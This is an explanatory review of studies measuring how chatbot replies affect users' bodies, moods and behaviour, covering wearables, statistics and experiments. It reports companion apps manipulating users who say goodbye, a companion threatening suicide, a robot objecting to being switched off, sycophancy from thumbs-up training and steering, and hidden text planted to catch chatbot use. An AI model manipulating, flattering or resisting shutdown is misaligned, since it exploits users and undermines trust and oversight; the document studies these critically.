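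This is the most interesting evidence for patterns, but it is weaker than it first appears. When the researchers averaged everyone's data, the matching state filled 67% to 100% of each film. In individuals it filled only 24% to 45%, compared with the 20% expected if people split their time evenly among the five states. People who reported stronger emotions didn't spend more time in the matching state. The study also used only one film per emotion, so the states may partly reflect the content of the films rather than the emotions. For instance, the amusement film showed a laughing baby, and viewers who laugh along will breathe differently. The researchers did rule out differences in brightness, contrast and sound as the explanation.

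The choice of test material can make biological patterns of emotion look more convincing than they are. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes how researchers often select films or music that separate the emotions as sharply as possible, train software to predict the emotion labels, and then treat its success as evidence that each emotion has a biological signature. The software may do worse on the less distinct emotions of daily life.

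Guilt is especially relevant to companion chatbots that plead with users not to leave. In *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, Stewart, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) gave participants false feedback, for example that they donated less than the average Canadian, and then showed them a related video. In 95 adults, guilt differed from amusement, disgust, pride, sadness and a neutral state on a combination of signals that included stomach rhythm and swallowing.

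The researchers expected guilt to be highly arousing, but skin conductance was lower in guilt than in the other four emotions. If that holds for chatbots, a guilt-inducing farewell could produce less sweating than a funny one. It may not hold, because the researchers suggest that participants became passive when they could do nothing about their guilt, whereas someone whose chatbot begs them to stay can act on it immediately. Guilt was also hard to produce. Participants named it as their main emotion for only 24% of the videos meant to cause it, and the researchers had to exclude seven people who never named it.

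Hoemann and colleagues found that patterns of heart activity didn't match particular emotions in daily life either. This counts against another defence of fingerprints, that laboratory emotions are too weak to produce them. The study recorded 46 people with sensors for about 14 days each, and a phone app asked what they were feeling when their heartbeat changed sharply without any movement. Each person had between three and eight recurring patterns, but people used the same word for several patterns and many words for the same pattern. The study covered only cardiovascular signals, and people often reported everyday states like "tired" and "calm", so distinct patterns could still exist in rarer, more intense emotions.

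Barrett co-authored Hoemann's study, Siegel's meta-analysis and the review of faces, so much of the evidence against fingerprints comes from the people who developed the rival theory. Still, the evidence for fingerprints consists mostly of modest differences between groups of moments, found under controlled conditions with many sensors. Barrett and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no bodily measure or combination of measures could reliably identify a particular emotion. Neither Pasquini's nor Stewart's results give researchers a way to do this for one user's response to a single reply.

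### Working backwards from a signal to an emotion

Experiments usually start with an emotion and measure how often a signal follows. Someone monitoring a chatbot has to estimate how often the emotion is present when the signal appears, and the two rates can be very different.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose 20% of chats are distressing, and that arousal rises in 70% of the distressing chats and 40% of the others. Out of 100 chats, 20 are distressing and 14 of those show a rise. Of the other 80, 32 show a rise, perhaps because the user laughed or sat up in the chair. That makes 46 rises, of which 14 come from distressing chats:

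P(distress | rise) = (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.14 / 0.46 ≈ 0.30

So a rise in arousal is some evidence of distress, since it increases the probability from 20% to about 30%. But an alarm that went off at every rise would be wrong more than two times out of three, and it would still miss 6 of the 20 distressing chats.

Reducing false alarms would help more than detecting more of the distressing chats. If arousal rose in every distressing chat but false alarms were no less common, a rise would mean distress 38% of the time. If arousal still rose in 70% of distressing chats but in only 10% of the others, a rise would mean distress 64% of the time. Researchers can reduce false alarms by having people sit still, keeping the room cool and discarding data recorded while they talk or type.

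Researchers can compare randomly assigned groups without diagnosing individuals, but false alarms still make differences between the groups harder to detect. Suppose one chatbot distresses people in 20% of chats and a second does so in 40%. With the same invented rates, arousal would rise in 46% of chats with the first and 52% with the second. A study would need roughly 1,100 chats with each chatbot to have the customary 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even then, it would show only that the second chatbot raised arousal more often, which could also happen if it were funnier.

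### What wristbands and headsets lose

Laboratories usually measure skin conductance on the palm or fingers, with gel to improve contact. People can't easily type with this equipment on, let alone wear it for a month, so studies outside the laboratory tend to use wristbands with dry electrodes. The wrist typically gives a weaker signal, and sweating there may also depend more on heat.

Peeters and colleagues tested the EmbracePlus, a research wristband that succeeded the widely used Empatica E4 after the E4 was discontinued in 2025. Fifty-three volunteers wore it on the same wrist as a research-grade sensor with gel electrodes. They did breathing exercises, named colours quickly while ignoring misleading words, and played a virtual-reality game in which they walked along a plank 80 storeys up. The researchers discarded 12 people's recordings because of poor signals. In seven of those cases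 the research-grade sensor had failed, so research-grade equipment doesn't guarantee usable data.

In the remaining 41 people, the two devices often disagreed. The average correlation between their signals was 0.30, and for seven people it was negative. The average rose only to 0.35 in the part of the session when people sat still, so movement doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The researchers had decided beforehand that the devices' counts of quick responses should be within 2.5 a minute of each other. The counts were that close for two of the 41 people.

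The wristband detected the plank walk on all four measures. During the colour task, which participants found less stressful, it detected a rise in the general level and in average fast activity, but not in the number or total size of quick responses, while the research-grade sensor detected a rise in all four. The wristband's readings were so low that many real responses probably fell below the usual cut-off for counting them.

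This is a problem for chatbot studies, because reading a message is presumably milder than walking a virtual plank and often milder than the colour task. The wristband also missed the quick responses that a researcher needs to link a reaction to a particular reply. The comparison may even overstate the wristband's accuracy, since both devices were on the wrist and the study did not test how well either matches a recording from the fingers.

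Wristbands are better at measuring the heart. *Immersive virtual reality for reducing public speaking anxiety in students*, a 2026 trial protocol, cites evidence that the EmbracePlus wristband closely matches clinical equipment on heart rate and heart rate variability under controlled conditions. The wristband measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, and such sensors lose accuracy when the wrist moves, as it does during typing. A chest strap avoids much of that problem.

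Consumer EEG headbands give software much less information than laboratory caps do for separating brain activity from blinks and muscle tension. A laboratory cap may have 32 or 64 electrodes with gel, while a headband often has about four dry ones on the forehead and around the ears. These sit close to the muscles that people use to frown and clench their jaws, so a headband that appears to detect a user's anger may be detecting a frown.

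## Experiments that recorded the body during conversations with AI

Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, tested whether people find bad medical news more stressful when it seems to come from an AI. They gave 163 healthy volunteers in Heidelberg a simulated diagnosis of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease. The volunteers knew this was a role-play and that nobody would really test them. In a first conversation, the doctor told them they had a one-in-three chance of having the disease. After a short break, they heard a genetic test was positive.

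The researchers randomly assigned people to a doctor in the room, a doctor on a video call, a text chatbot or a talking avatar. They told people in the chatbot and avatar groups that the doctor was an AI.

Afterwards, people rated how stressful and challenging the experience had been, from 0 to 100. The average was 63.5 with a human doctor and 52.1 with the supposed AI, nearly half a standard deviation lower. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They found this difference in an exploratory analysis that merged the four groups into two. No pairwise comparison of the four groups was significant. Merging them still seems reasonable, because the averages were similar within each pair (63.3 and 63.7 with humans, 51.1 and 53.0 with the supposed AI).

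The researchers also took five saliva samples from each person. Cortisol fell in every condition, but about one and a half times as steeply (on a logarithmic scale) with the supposed AI. That difference remained after they adjusted for factors such as age, sex and smoking, but the avatar group's steeper fall compared with the in-person group was no longer significant.

Cortisol fell in every condition, so the study doesn't show that human doctors raised it. People may have arrived tense and then relaxed, and cortisol falls for most of the day anyway. The human doctors might have slowed that fall, or the supposed AI might have sped it up. Mayer and colleagues argue that the type of consultation must have caused the difference because the groups started at the same level. This is a good argument that the consultations had different effects, but not that either kind was stressful. A group that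 sat quietly instead of seeing a doctor would have helped test that.

### Who was really talking

No AI took part in the study. In what is called a Wizard of Oz design, the three researchers who played the doctors also secretly ran the chatbot and the avatar, choosing from prepared passages and typing extra answers when necessary. The results therefore concern how people respond when they think they are talking to an AI, and can't show how stressful a real system's replies would be. The data are from 2022, before most people had used a modern chatbot.

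The design kept the information much the same for everyone by using one script for all four versions, but the doctor's supposed identity changed along with the medium. Nobody exchanged text messages with a doctor they believed was human, so the lower stress could have come from reading text or watching an animation rather than from believing that the doctor was an AI.

The chatbot group may also have absorbed less of the bad news. They answered 86% of the closed questions about it correctly, compared with 93% to 96% in the other groups. When asked whether they had ever felt that they might really have the disease, the avatar group gave an average rating of 32 out of 100, compared with 45 to 48 in the other groups. This difference wasn't significant, but people who found the scenario more believable generally reported more stress, so the avatar may have been less stressful partly because it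 was less convincing. Believability can't explain the chatbot group's low stress, because they found the scenario about as believable as the human groups did.

### A cat, a woman and a ball

In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, Zhang, Wang and Peng (2026) had 42 students in China talk aloud about everyday stress with a virtual doctor running on GPT-4. Each student met three versions of the doctor in varying order: a woman, a cat, and a ball with eyes and hands. A chest strap recorded their heartbeats during three minutes of rest before each conversation and for three minutes afterwards.

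Mood ratings on the PANAS didn't differ detectably between the avatars, but heart rate variability did. A measure of beat-to-beat variation that mainly reflects vagus nerve activity rose after sessions with the cat, changed little after sessions with the woman and fell slightly after sessions with the ball. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the body may register differences that people don't report.

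Their own data suggest a simpler explanation. The students also rated the doctor, and the cat scored highest on all six scales. Satisfaction, for example, averaged 3.5 out of 5 for the cat, 2.9 for the woman and 2.6 for the ball. So self-report did detect a difference when the questions were about the doctor. The PANAS also leaves out calm, which is probably what a friendly cat is most likely to make people feel.

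The avatars had identical instructions, but GPT-4 wrote new replies in every conversation, so the cat may have said different things from the ball. The researchers didn't record how long people waited for replies. Students' breathing or posture may also have differed between avatars. Their speech is a less likely explanation, because they talked for about as long with each avatar.

The paper also contains errors. Its average ages for men (23.4) and women (21.6) are both higher than its average for the whole group (21.1), which is impossible. Its effect sizes for heart rate variability are larger than its test statistics allow.

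### Empathetic faces and emotional voices

*Empathetic Conversational Agents* (Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a "digital human", an animated woman who talks on a screen. In Auckland, 23 people discussed emotional photographs with the agent. One version gave neutral replies and showed no expression while listening. The other estimated the person's emotions from skin conductance, pulse and EEG, and tried to mirror those emotions in its face and its choice of prepared replies.

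People rated the mirroring version as more empathetic. Their hearts beat more slowly and with more variation, and their skin responses were larger. EEG showed no difference, perhaps because talking creates a lot of electrical noise.

Saffaryazdi and colleagues interpret the heart result as better emotional regulation and the skin result as greater arousal and engagement. But some participants called the empathetic version weird or said it made them nervous. A slower heart and larger skin responses are also common when people pay attention to something new or odd, so the digital human's strangeness might explain both results.

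It is also unclear how empathetic the mirroring version was. The software matched people's own ratings of whether they felt pleasant or unpleasant 57% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time, and did somewhat better on arousal, at 69%. The digital human must therefore often have mirrored the wrong feeling. The same signals also both controlled the digital human and served as the outcome measure. If the software classified someone as excited, the digital human looked more excited, which could have excited the person further.

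*Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human on Loneliness, Stress* (Loveys, Sagar and colleagues, 2021), an older trial from Auckland, randomly assigned 198 adults to versions of a digital human that all followed the same script. The 15-minute conversation started with people's names and moved on to increasingly personal questions, such as when they had last felt lonely. An actor recorded every line twice, once with emotion and once neutrally. The screen showed an emotional face, a neutral face or nothing.

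The researchers had usable wristband data from 170 people. Average skin conductance was about 80% higher with the emotional voice, while heart rate and skin temperature didn't differ. People found the emotional voice more caring but felt less supported by it (59 out of 100, compared with 66 for the neutral voice). A company that measured only skin conductance might have taken the extra arousal as a sign that the emotional voice was working. Loveys and colleagues suggest that people felt less supported because the voice expressed emotion about the agent's own lines and didn't respond to what the person had just said.

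The skin conductance result is fragile, though, because the researchers compared averages over the whole conversation without subtracting each person's resting level. Conductance varied so much between people that a few who sweat heavily could have produced much of the difference.

### When wristbands find nothing

In *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 20 young adults answer reading questions, plan events, write poems and reflect on a favourite film or album. Each person did each kind of task once with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Word and once without it. With Copilot, people reported less mental effort and more enjoyment on every task except the personal reflection.

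Heart rate, heart rate variability and skin conductance showed no significant effect of Copilot. Neither did blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which a device on the forehead tracked with infrared light. Russell and colleagues conclude that any effects on the body outside the brain were not extreme.

This is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect on the body. The researchers lost wristband data from six people, which left 14. The wristband also detected no difference between the four tasks. Writing a poem and answering a reading test may affect the body in the same way, or the wristband may not have been sensitive enough, especially on people who were typing. The study had no deliberately stressful task that could have settled this. A null result would also be compatible with the ratings, because people can enjoy something more without becoming more aroused.

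In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Physiological Markers of Stress During Conversational Agent Interactions* (2022), 21 people gave a speech in a stressful interview and then talked to an agent that a human was secretly controlling. Among the ten who had rested beforehand, heart rate averaged 4.1 beats per minute above rest during the speech and 1.2 below rest with the agent. The rise during the speech showed that the sensors could detect stress, which makes the lack of a reaction to the agent more informative. However, the agent always came after the speech, so relief at finishing could have hidden mild stress.

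### Teachers and other human partners

*Moods, Bots, and Bodies*, a Singapore study, compared 30 students who spent 25 minutes brainstorming with either a teacher or a chatbot. The students wore the EmbracePlus, a wristband that missed many quick skin responses when Peeters and colleagues tested it. The signals changed over time in similar ways in both groups, but total cardiovascular activation was higher with the chatbot, so the study can be hard to classify as a null result.

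Researchers get such a total by adding up a signal over the whole session. If one student's pulse stays at 65 beats per minute for 25 minutes and another's stays at 80, the totals are 1,625 and 2,000 beats, even though neither pulse changed. Unless researchers subtract each person's resting level, a difference in totals could mean only that one group had faster resting pulses, which can easily happen by chance in such small groups.

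In the mood ratings, both groups felt better afterwards, but the teacher's students gained more positive feelings, while the chatbot's students reported more stress and discouragement. People in the medical experiment found humans more stressful, but the two results may not conflict, because a teacher who encourages students is doing something very different from a doctor who delivers a diagnosis. Some students preferred the chatbot because they felt less judged, according to Nanyang Technological University's *What our body's response reveals about AI in the classroom* (2025). Mayer's team suggest the same reason for the lower stress with their supposed AI.

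The largest of these experiments randomly assigned 297 people to a human conversation, a chatbot conversation or a control condition. In *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) report that both kinds of conversation lowered heart rate variability, and that talking to a human reduced loneliness more. They suggest that human conversation strains the body in the short term but brings greater psychological benefits. But the drop in heart rate variability could simply come from talking and concentrating. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes.

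### What the results add up to

These experiments give some evidence that an AI's voice, appearance or supposed identity can affect the body, but they don't show a consistent bodily response to AI. Heart rate variability rose after people talked to a virtual cat, fell during conversations with both humans and chatbots, and didn't change detectably with Copilot. These results aren't directly comparable, because some studies compared a conversation with rest and others compared two conversations. None of the signals showed whether people felt comforted, uneasy or just interested.

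Most of the studies were small. Small studies often miss real effects and tend to overestimate the size of any significant effects they find. Large differences between people make this worse. In the medical experiment, about 80% of the variation in cortisol was between people rather than between samples from the same person. In the 2022 experiment, people's heart rates with the agent correlated at 0.97 with their resting heart rates. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing each person in several conditions, as the cat and Copilot studies did.

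Researchers also test many outcomes at once. The 2021 voice trial had eight main outcomes. For each one, the researchers tested the effects of face, voice and gender, plus every combination of the three, which makes seven tests per outcome and 56 in total. With the usual 5% threshold, they could expect about three significant results even if nothing had any effect:

56 × 0.05 = 2.8

Mayer's team found seven significant results in 56 tests, more than expected by chance, so some are probably real, but it is hard to know which. None would remain significant under the strictest correction for that many tests. The skin conductance result, with a p-value of 0.03, is one of the less secure findings. The team registered the study in advance but chose not to correct for the number of tests across the study, because doing so would have made real effects harder to detect.

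A long list of significant results can also contain the same finding several times. The empathetic digital human changed 13 of 14 measures of heart activity, but the researchers calculated all 14 from the same heartbeats. For skin responses, they counted the standard deviation and the variance as separate results. Variance is the standard deviation squared, and their test used only the order of the values, so both measures had to produce the same result.

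The studies also say very little about the wording of replies, which is what developers of text chatbots can most easily change.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Were the AI's words the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Supposed identity, together with text, speech and physical presence | Mostly, from a shared script |
| Zhang and colleagues | Avatar | No, GPT-4 wrote new replies |
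| Saffaryazdi and colleagues | Facial expressions and replies together | No |
| Russell and colleagues | Copilot or no assistant | No second AI to compare |
| *Moods, Bots, and Bodies* | Teacher or chatbot | No second AI to compare |
| Loveys and colleagues | Voice and face | Yes |
| Proctor and colleagues | Human, chatbot or control | No second AI to compare |

Researchers deliberately changed an AI's replies in only one of these experiments, the one with the digital human that mirrored emotions, and they changed its face at the same time. None of the experiments can therefore show whether one sentence upsets people more than another.

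### Testing the wording alone

A test of wording needs replies that differ only in their words. The farewell plea that De Freitas and colleagues studied would be a good candidate. People could chat freely with a companion app until they said goodbye, then randomly receive either a plea to stay or an ordinary farewell. Everyone would know they were talking to an AI. The two replies would have the same length and reading difficulty, and would appear on the same screen after the same delay. Researchers would need to prewrite only the final reply, so the rest of the conversation could remain natural.

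The plea would still be more surprising than the farewell, and surprise alone can make people sweat. Researchers could therefore give a third group an equally surprising reply with no emotional appeal, such as "Before you go, did you know that an octopus has three hearts?" If this group sweated as much as the group that got the plea, the reaction to the plea might be mostly surprise. The researchers would need to check in advance that people found the two replies equally surprising.

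They would also need many different pleas, farewells and odd facts. With only one of each, the result might depend on a particular phrase, such as "I need you". Skin responses usually shrink with repetition, and later pleas would no longer be surprising, so each person should probably see only one or a few. That means recruiting more people.

Because the reaction would last only seconds, the researchers would need finger electrodes instead of a wristband, ideally with sensors over the brow as well. The app would record exactly when the reply appeared and wait about ten seconds before letting people type. The researchers would choose one main signal and one time window before collecting data. They could end each session with a sudden loud noise, which should produce a clear skin response in most people. If someone didn't respond to the noise, their lack of response to the plea would mean very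 little.

A further version could also vary the supposed author. The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* describes an experiment that did this without body sensors. German students exchanged messages with a partner whose replies had been written in advance by either people or a language model. The researchers told some students that the partner was human and others that it was an AI. A similar experiment with sensors, comparing two wordings instead of two kinds of actual author, would show whether the same plea affects people differently when they think a human wrote it.

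## What people do straight after an emotional message

With a behavioural measure, researchers give people something to do after an AI's message instead of asking how it made them feel. They vary the message at random, give everyone the same choice afterwards, and record how many people act or for how long.

The act should require people to give up something, such as time, effort or money. People can easily say they care about a chatbot, but they are less likely to give up ten minutes for it. Kirk and colleagues used time when they let people choose a longer goodbye after a month. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 360 people for a donation, but the €10 they could give was virtual, so donating cost them nothing. People felt worse after talking to a pessimistic chatbot, yet gave slightly more (p = 0.05).

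An early version of the method used an off switch. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, let 85 people turn off a robot they had just interacted with. People were more likely to leave it on if it objected. They hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine before objecting, which the researchers hadn't expected. Either sympathy or surprise could explain the hesitation.

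### How often companion apps resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of this kind, on chatbot farewells. They first searched real conversations for 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", to check whether people say goodbye to chatbots. At least one appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellbeing app Flourish.

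For the audit, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. Two of them then sorted the replies by tactic.

They classed 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz as manipulative, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, whose maker De Freitas advises, had none. The widely quoted figure of 37% is 374 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps. Including Flourish's 200 replies would lower it to 31%.

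Both figures are shares of farewells, and most conversations don't include a goodbye. If people said goodbye on those five apps as often as they did on Cleverbot, about 9% of conversations would contain a manipulative reply (0.23 × 0.37). The audit had no human users, so it measured how often apps use these tactics but couldn't measure their emotional impact.

### Where the "14 times" comes from

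The abstract describes experiments with 3,300 US adults, but the three samples add up to 3,458. Of these, 1,137 only read a short exchange and imagined being the user, so the evidence on behaviour comes from the other 2,321.

In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They then followed a pop-up instruction to choose and send one of three farewells. Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random, and a button for ending the conversation appeared. People could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra minutes but didn't announce this beforehand, so people who stayed thought the extra time was unpaid.

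The software counted the seconds people stayed after Jessie's reply, the messages they sent and the words they wrote. The table shows the averages and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit. The researchers didn't test a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which made up 3% of those replies.

| Jessie's reply | Share in the audit | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
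| An ordinary, kind goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| A promise of "one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| A plea not to leave | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies significantly increased all three counts. The "up to 14×" in the abstract refers to messages after the promise of one more thing:

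(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The *increase* was more than 14 times the baseline. Time rose by about five times the baseline and words by about six.

The multiple is large mainly because the baseline is small. People who got an ordinary goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages, so at least three-quarters of them sent none. The promise added about 3.4 messages, 15 words and 82 seconds. The messages averaged fewer than five words, and a typical one was "Sure what is it?"

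Some of the increase may have nothing to do with emotion. People had to reply to hear the "one more thing", whereas a kind goodbye ends the conversation. The experiment had no unemotional question for comparison. People also said goodbye because the pop-up told them to, not because they had decided to leave, so some may have been happy to carry on.

Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the promise with an ordinary goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The promise worked about equally well after both, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on rapport, although 15 minutes is too short to test this in an established relationship.

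### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the main experiment, people rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable they had expected it to be to continue. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much a reply changes a feeling compared with the ordinary goodbye, and *b* is how much engagement increases with each additional point of that feeling among people who got the same reply. If either is zero, the feeling can't explain the engagement.

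Curiosity helped to explain the increases in time, messages and words after the promise of one more thing. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not the extra time, which suggests quick retorts. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increases.

The extra time people spend in a chat doesn't show which emotion a reply caused. The promise and the grabbed arm both kept people for a minute or more, but the promise made people curious, while the grabbed arm drew the most hostile answers, such as "Are you threatening me?" In the experiment where people imagined the exchange, they rated their likelihood of quitting the app at an average of 74 out of 100 after the grabbed arm, 70 after the plea, 48 after "You're leaving already?", 46 after a flat goodbye and 43 after the promise. A company that judged replies only by minutes would therefore prefer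 the grabbed arm to "You're leaving already?", despite the higher risk of losing users.

The evidence for anger and curiosity is weaker than the evidence that people stayed, because it rests on self-report. People also rated their feelings after the extra chat, which could have influenced their answers. Someone who had to say goodbye three times might remember being angry from the start. The researchers assigned the replies at random but couldn't assign the feelings. Naturally curious people may both give higher curiosity ratings and chat for longer.

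Curiosity also seems to explain only a small part of the effect. In the experiment that varied the length of the chat, rated curiosity accounted for 6 to 7 extra seconds. If the promise added about as much time there as in the main experiment (82 seconds), curiosity explains less than a tenth of the added time.

Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply at least once. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them, were polite in 43%, showed curiosity in 31% and reacted negatively in 15%. After the plea, 54% were polite and only 2% were curious. The rating scales didn't measure politeness, so the mediation analysis couldn't have detected its influence.

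Guilt might matter more to people who have known a chatbot for months. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another woman's companion threatened to kill itself if she left, which left her afraid to try another AI relationship. The interviews can't show how common such experiences are. An app's log might record only some extra use in the first case and a closed account in the second, and so miss the women's doubt and fear.

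### Leftover emotion in an email

Emotion from one conversation can also affect how people treat someone else, so researchers can set an unrelated task straight after the chat and look for signs of emotion in how people do it. This behavioural measure doesn't require people to rate their feelings, and they may not realise that researchers are looking for signs of emotion.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, recruited 200 US employees who supervise other people. They randomly assigned each participant to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while working with it on a public statement about a faulty toy and on an ethical dilemma. The participants then wrote a short email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. To catch cheating, the researchers hid white text in the task with an instruction to use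 the word "oblivious", which people would copy if they pasted the task into a chatbot. They excluded 19 emails that contained the word.

Two raters who didn't know which group each email came from scored the remaining 151 emails from 1 to 5. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.2 for negative emotion, compared with 1.4 for emails from people who had praised it. The emails from people who had blamed it also scored higher for hostility (2.1 versus 1.2) and disappointment (2.8 versus 1.6).

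These differences are between the blame and praise groups. Bernays and colleagues don't report a significant difference between either group and the neutral one, so blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. If bad feeling carried over, people who had expressed anger should also have written harsher emails, but the paper doesn't report that they did. People who had just practised telling ChatGPT to be ashamed of its work may have reused the wording without feeling anything. About a quarter of the original participants are also missing from the analysis, which could have made the groups less comparable.

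Even if the emotion was real, ChatGPT's replies didn't cause it, because the researchers had told people which tone to use with it. The same task could measure the emotional impact of an AI response if researchers varied the chatbot's tone and let people answer as they liked. A message to a real colleague would be a stronger test, since being rude to an imaginary one has no consequences.

### Time spent, return visits and thumbs-up ratings

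Companies can collect behavioural data on a far larger scale than researchers can. OpenAI tests new models on a small share of its users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. These tests can show that a new model changed what people do, but not whether they felt better or worse.

Time spent is hard to count. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, the researchers capped each session at 120 minutes because people may leave an app open without using it. Active time is also ambiguous, because a comforting chatbot might keep people talking or might help them so quickly that they leave. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links heavier use to lower wellbeing later on, through continued heavy use, but the effects are tiny and correlational.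 Developers could make time more informative by separating the minutes before a goodbye from the minutes after it, and by counting how often people have to repeat that they are leaving.

Return visits are better evidence that people want something from a chatbot, since they aren't staying because of an unanswered question. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent but treats daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign of usefulness. That is reasonable for a tool that fixes spreadsheets, but people may also return to a companion chatbot out of loneliness, habit or dependence. One man interviewed by Chen and Hiniker wanted to quit the companion app Kindroid but kept going back because its animated characters seemed so lifelike. People badly upset by a chatbot may never return, so data on returning users will tend to leave them out.

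A thumbs-up is a one-click self-report, and the person could be rewarding accuracy, kindness or agreement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Conversations with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average.

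Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when people had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, and these people often expressed regret. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore seem to detect harm mainly when people have noticed it. The data cover only users who chose to rate, and the researchers couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a different reply.

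Training on these ratings can make the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, and the model became too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update and said the changes had weakened the main signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the thumbs data may have been only part of the cause.

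Longer satisfaction questionnaires don't necessarily solve this. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested the same model with different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model was right 82% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% if told to flatter. In experiments with about 400 people, users found the accurate version less satisfying and less respectful than the others. Their ratings of the default and flattering versions didn't differ significantly. Among the half who used the model for feedback on emails, the quality of the final drafts didn't differ significantly either.

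What people do away from the chatbot may be a better guide to whether it helped, since actions such as walking take more effort than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the trial of physical-activity coaches, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, average step counts rose more with the empathetic versions, although people often preferred the one without empathy. However, the trial had only 13 participants, and the step counts came from questionnaires.

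## Follow-up over weeks and in health records

A survey taken straight after a conversation can't show whether the effect will fade, reverse, build up or reach the rest of the person's life. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing, but the difference had gone two to three weeks later. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

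The researchers also used short depression and anxiety questionnaires with clinical cut-offs. About 6% to 8% of people in each group had deteriorated by the follow-up weeks later, which is well over a hundred people. The rate was about the same among people who had only chatted with the chatbot about their hobbies, so the personal advice probably wasn't responsible. Without that comparison group, the deterioration could have looked like evidence of harm.

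### Advice that people say they followed

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. The two rates are hard to compare because hobby advice, such as trying a new recipe, is very different from advice to confront a partner.

Nobody checked whether participants had done what they said. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or wanted to look good. Those who said they had followed the advice also reported larger gains in wellbeing, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Some people may be more willing to make changes, or to give researchers the answers they seem to want.

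More than 60% of people reported following the advice, even when software classified it as high-stakes. But someone a chatbot had advised to resign might have answered yes after only updating their CV, which would be less worrying than if they had resigned.

### Five strengths of warmth

Kirk and colleagues took many more measurements in their four-week trial. To build five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, they first derived a pattern in the model's internal activations that separates warm replies from formal ones, using thousands of pairs of replies in the two styles. They then added the pattern at full or half strength (+1 and +0.5), subtracted it at the same strengths (−1 and −0.5), or left the model unchanged (0). Replies from the warm versions included jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and expressions of personal interest in the user.

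Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

However, the steering that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of steering strengths than the trial used. Some of the effects that the researchers attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from sycophancy.

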